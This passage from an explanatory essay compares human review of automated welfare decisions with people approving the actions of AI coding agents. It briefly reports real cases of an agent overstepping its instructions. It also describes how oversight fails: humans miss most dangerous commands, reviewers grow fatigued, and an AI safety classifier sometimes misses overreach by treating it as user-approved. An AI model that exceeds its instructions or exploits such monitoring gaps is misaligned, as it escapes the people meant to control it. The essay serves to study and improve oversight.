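An agency that examines only overrides and complaints will miss wrongful denials that the reviewer approved and the claimant did not complain about. It can find some of these by rechecking a random sample of decisions where the reviewer agreed with the system. State and federal quality teams already audit a random sample of Colorado's unemployment decisions each quarter, according to Magesh and colleagues.

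Suppose reviewers have agreed with 30,000 results and correctly overridden another 600. A second reviewer, who can't see the first reviewer's decisions, re-examines 200 of the agreements and finds that six, or 3 per cent, were wrong. That suggests the first reviewers missed about 900 errors and caught 600 out of 1,500, or 40 per cent. With such a small sample, the number of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 330 to 1,930, which would mean they caught between 24 and 65 per cent. A larger sample would narrow the range, but it would not correct for a second reviewer trusting the same faulty database as the first.

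Inserted errors avoid that problem because the agency knows the right answer. Its staff invent claimants, attach a neighbour's car or someone else's salary to their records, and mix the files into the ordinary queue. Suppose they insert 60 such errors and the reviewers catch all of them. The true miss rate may still be above zero, because the reviewers may have been lucky. If they normally missed 5 per cent of errors, they would have a 4.6 per cent chance of catching 60 in a row (0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times). The 95 per cent upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance is exactly 5 per cent:

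1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The agency can therefore be fairly confident that reviewers miss no more than about 5 per cent of errors of this kind. The table shows how this upper limit changes with the number of inserted errors.

| Inserted errors | Missed | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0% | 22% |
| 60 | 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 60 | 3 | 5% | 12% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1% |

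If each of the five reviewers gets 12 of the 60 errors, a perfect score is good evidence that the team catches errors, but a reviewer who finds all 12 could still be missing a fifth of errors overall. Reviewing the 60 files at 12 minutes each takes only 2 per cent of the team's time over 20 working days. The agency also has to insert sound cases, or a reviewer who overrides everything would get full marks.

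The result applies only to errors like the inserted ones. A team that catches every false car record may still miss false salary records, so the agency also needs random rechecks to find errors of kinds nobody thought to insert. The tests also have to continue after training ends. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an opinion piece by a social psychologist, calls for governments to test whether staff can still detect failures after repeated use of a system. In Spatola's research, people came to rely more on tools that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious mistakes.

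### Give the appeal body power over the system

Australian tribunal members could cancel a Robodebt debt but could not stop Centrelink from issuing more. An appeal body with wider powers could order an agency to stop using a faulty method, find everyone it had affected and reopen their cases. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say oversight includes the power to modify, suspend or end a system's use.

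If a faulty rule harms 10,000 people and 100 of them appeal successfully, an ordinary tribunal corrects 1 per cent of the errors. An order to reopen every case could reach the other 9,900. Michigan's general re-examination of its fraud findings is the best evidence that reopening every case works.

An appeal body can also mistakenly suspend a sound check for everybody, so the agency would need a quick route to a higher court. The appeal body would need staff who understand data and a legal right to see how the software works, which Telangana's government refused to show the public. Agencies will resist these powers most when a correction is expensive, so the appeal body should not depend on the agency for its budget or appointments.

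### Green's test before adoption

All of these measures assume that the agency is already using the system. Green would require the agency to justify both the system and the human review before using the system. He would ban some uses, such as police use of facial recognition. For other high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to publish a written case in two parts.

The first step would be to explain why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. Green's test considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests for that task and is open to inspection. Under this test, people should decide alone if the decision needs much judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If the decision follows clear rules and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the decision-making, and too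 much human involvement could make the results worse. In other cases, people should decide unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

The agency would then have to show that people can do the checking it assigns them. Green suggests laboratory tests with members of the public, then tests with the officials who would use the system, and continued monitoring after adoption. Unless the agency produces this evidence, everyone should assume the human review does not work.

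The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their proposals, invite comments and respond to them. If a system later harmed people, the argument would be more about whether the agency's leaders should have adopted it than about which clerk missed the error.

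The Colorado agency's trial of an AI tool that drafts follow-up questions shows what the evidence might look like. Eight officials alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and produced 788 sets of questions. Six quality reviewers and managers made 1,598 blind comparisons. All eight officials called the tool useful. Quality reviewers preferred its unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent, by 54 per cent to 31, although this rests on only 90 comparisons. But the tool saved officials an average of just four seconds per draft and did not measurably improve their questions.

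An agency that had only surveyed its staff or looked at old files would have concluded that the tool worked, which strongly supports Green's insistence on controlled tests. But the trial did not settle whether to adopt the tool. Magesh and colleagues think it would probably help during a surge in claims, when agencies hire many inexperienced staff, and the trial did not reproduce those conditions. The trial also measured the quality of the questions, not whether claimants got the right decision.

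Green's proposal would be expensive for a small agency. Colorado took officials away from live cases, and its backlog limited how many it could spare. Delaying an algorithm can also hurt claimants if the existing process is bad. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44 per cent of food stamp refusals in the United States are wrong, and report that the share of unemployment benefits paid on time fell from 90 to 52 per cent during the pandemic. An agency can, as Green answers, improve its service in other ways while it does without an algorithm, but those also take time and money.

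An agency also has to weigh the cost against the cost of failure, which for Robodebt was about A$2.4 billion. Centrelink could have exposed the flaw for a tiny fraction of that sum by comparing averaged earnings with real payslips in a few hundred old files. The requirement for public approval is a weaker safeguard, because voters who believe that benefit fraud is widespread may approve a harsh system, especially if the people it wrongly denies are few and poor. An agency that can afford only one half of Green's process should choose the evidence. Magesh and colleagues favour introducing systems in stages, which would let an agency gather some of this evidence on a small scale while it keeps paying the people affected.

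### People who approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. A coding agent, for instance, writes software by editing files and running commands, and often asks its user for permission. When it asks, the user sees the action before it takes effect and has full power to refuse it, an advantage that most reviewers of welfare decisions lack. She prevents a mistake only if she recognises it and refuses the action.

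Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve almost all of its permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93 per cent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 97 per cent. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless.

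A benefits agency could test its reviewers by inserting errors into the decisions they check. Anthropic ran a similar test with 1,053 paid testers who worked with an AI agent, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. They caught about 17 per cent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

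The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. People who click quickly may also have been more common among those who reached 50 requests, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Even so, these factors are unlikely to fully explain such a low catch rate. Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people think more carefully when they are asked a few substantial questions than when they are asked many small ones.

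Surveys have found similar results. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions this way, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The sample was not random and the developers reported their own habits, but they had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that how closely people checked an agent depended on their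 trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action.

### Confident reviewers who miss the error

Checking an agent's finished work is also difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some of the faulty code passed the exercise's basic checks, although the instructions warned that these did not cover every requirement. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 hidden defects (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An agency therefore can't rely on its reviewers to say when a case is beyond their ability to check.

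Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Repairing a defect after finding it also takes time, so the difference does not prove that more time would have raised the catch rate.

Feedback may have helped participants fix hidden defects. They fixed 10 of 36 in the first three tasks, and 18 of 35 after seeing how their solutions had performed. Practice could account for some of the improvement, since every participant got feedback before the second round. The result is still a good reason to tell reviewers promptly how they did on inserted errors.

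### Volume, fatigue and blame

The volume of work is a problem in both settings. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 per cent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. A benefits agency with 1,200 flags and five reviewers has the same problem.

Monotony also wears down people who check chatbots. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their corrections changed anything. After the researchers redesigned the screen, a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and the tutors liked being able to share examples with each other. They remained unsure that their work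 mattered, and had some reason to doubt it, since the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. An interface can't fix that problem because the tutors, like the Australian tribunal members, needed someone to act on the errors they found.

Blame also falls on the person with the least control over the design. Mitchell and colleagues complain that companies tell users to double-check an agent's work but give them few tools to do it. This resembles Green's objection that human review shifts responsibility to junior staff. However, a developer who approves a destructive command may lose her own work, whereas a caseworker who approves a wrongful denial does not suffer the resulting hardship. Developers therefore have more reason to be careful than caseworkers, which makes their approval habits more worrying.

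### Speed, expertise and persuasion

A strict limit on unreviewed actions is a bigger drawback for an AI agent than for a benefits agency, which can hold its letters until a reviewer is free. An agent that waits for a person at every step is much less useful, so it makes sense to save interruptions for actions that nobody can undo. For example, a user can restore an earlier version of an edited file, but she can't recall confidential data once the agent has published it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests make clear whether an action is reversible. They also warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may reflect fatigue.

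Most reviewers of welfare decisions could understand an automated system's mistake if they had the right document. A ration dealer, for example, needs no training to recognise a regular customer. But someone who supervises a coding agent may face a command she has never seen, in a program she did not write. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent, although these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Mitchell and colleagues fear that people will lose the skills they need for oversight as agents take over the work, which may also happen to welfare caseworkers.

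An agent can describe what it did in fluent, sensible prose, unlike a fingerprint reader, which shows only that a match has failed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of how users check an agent that searches the web. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In one study, participants spotted 39 per cent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks were not evenly matched.

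The researchers then built the list into a new interface. People judged 77 per cent of answers correctly with it and 73 per cent with the old one, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small study. They found errors faster with the new interface, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. Better explanations can therefore make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. As benefits agencies start to use language models to summarise files and recommend decisions, their reviewers will face the same problem.

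### AI as the first reviewer

In August 2026 Anthropic began making review by a separate AI model the default in Claude Code. The model examines risky actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. It reads the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. The software goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

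This check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, or 89 per cent. The human testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so adding them as a second check would have made very little difference. The automated check blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session lasted.

Anthropic reports a weaker result for an earlier version of the check, which missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Both results come from Anthropic's tests of its own product, and the company still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes.

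A benefits agency could use AI in a similar way, to read all 1,200 proposed denials and pick out 150 for its five reviewers. This would be riskier than it is for software, because a wrongly blocked coding agent usually just tries another approach, while a wrongly blocked payment can leave a family without food. The agency should therefore let the AI reviewer stop denials but never payments, and keep paying anyone whose case is in doubt.

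The AI reviewer also needs evidence that the first system did not have. If it reads the same record that wrongly listed Bismillah Bee's husband as the owner of another man's car, it will probably repeat the mistake, however carefully it reasons. It would need the car's registration details or a report from a home visit. The agency would also have to give its human reviewers a random sample of the denials that the AI reviewer had approved. Otherwise, nobody would look at the other 1,050 denials unless the claimants complained.
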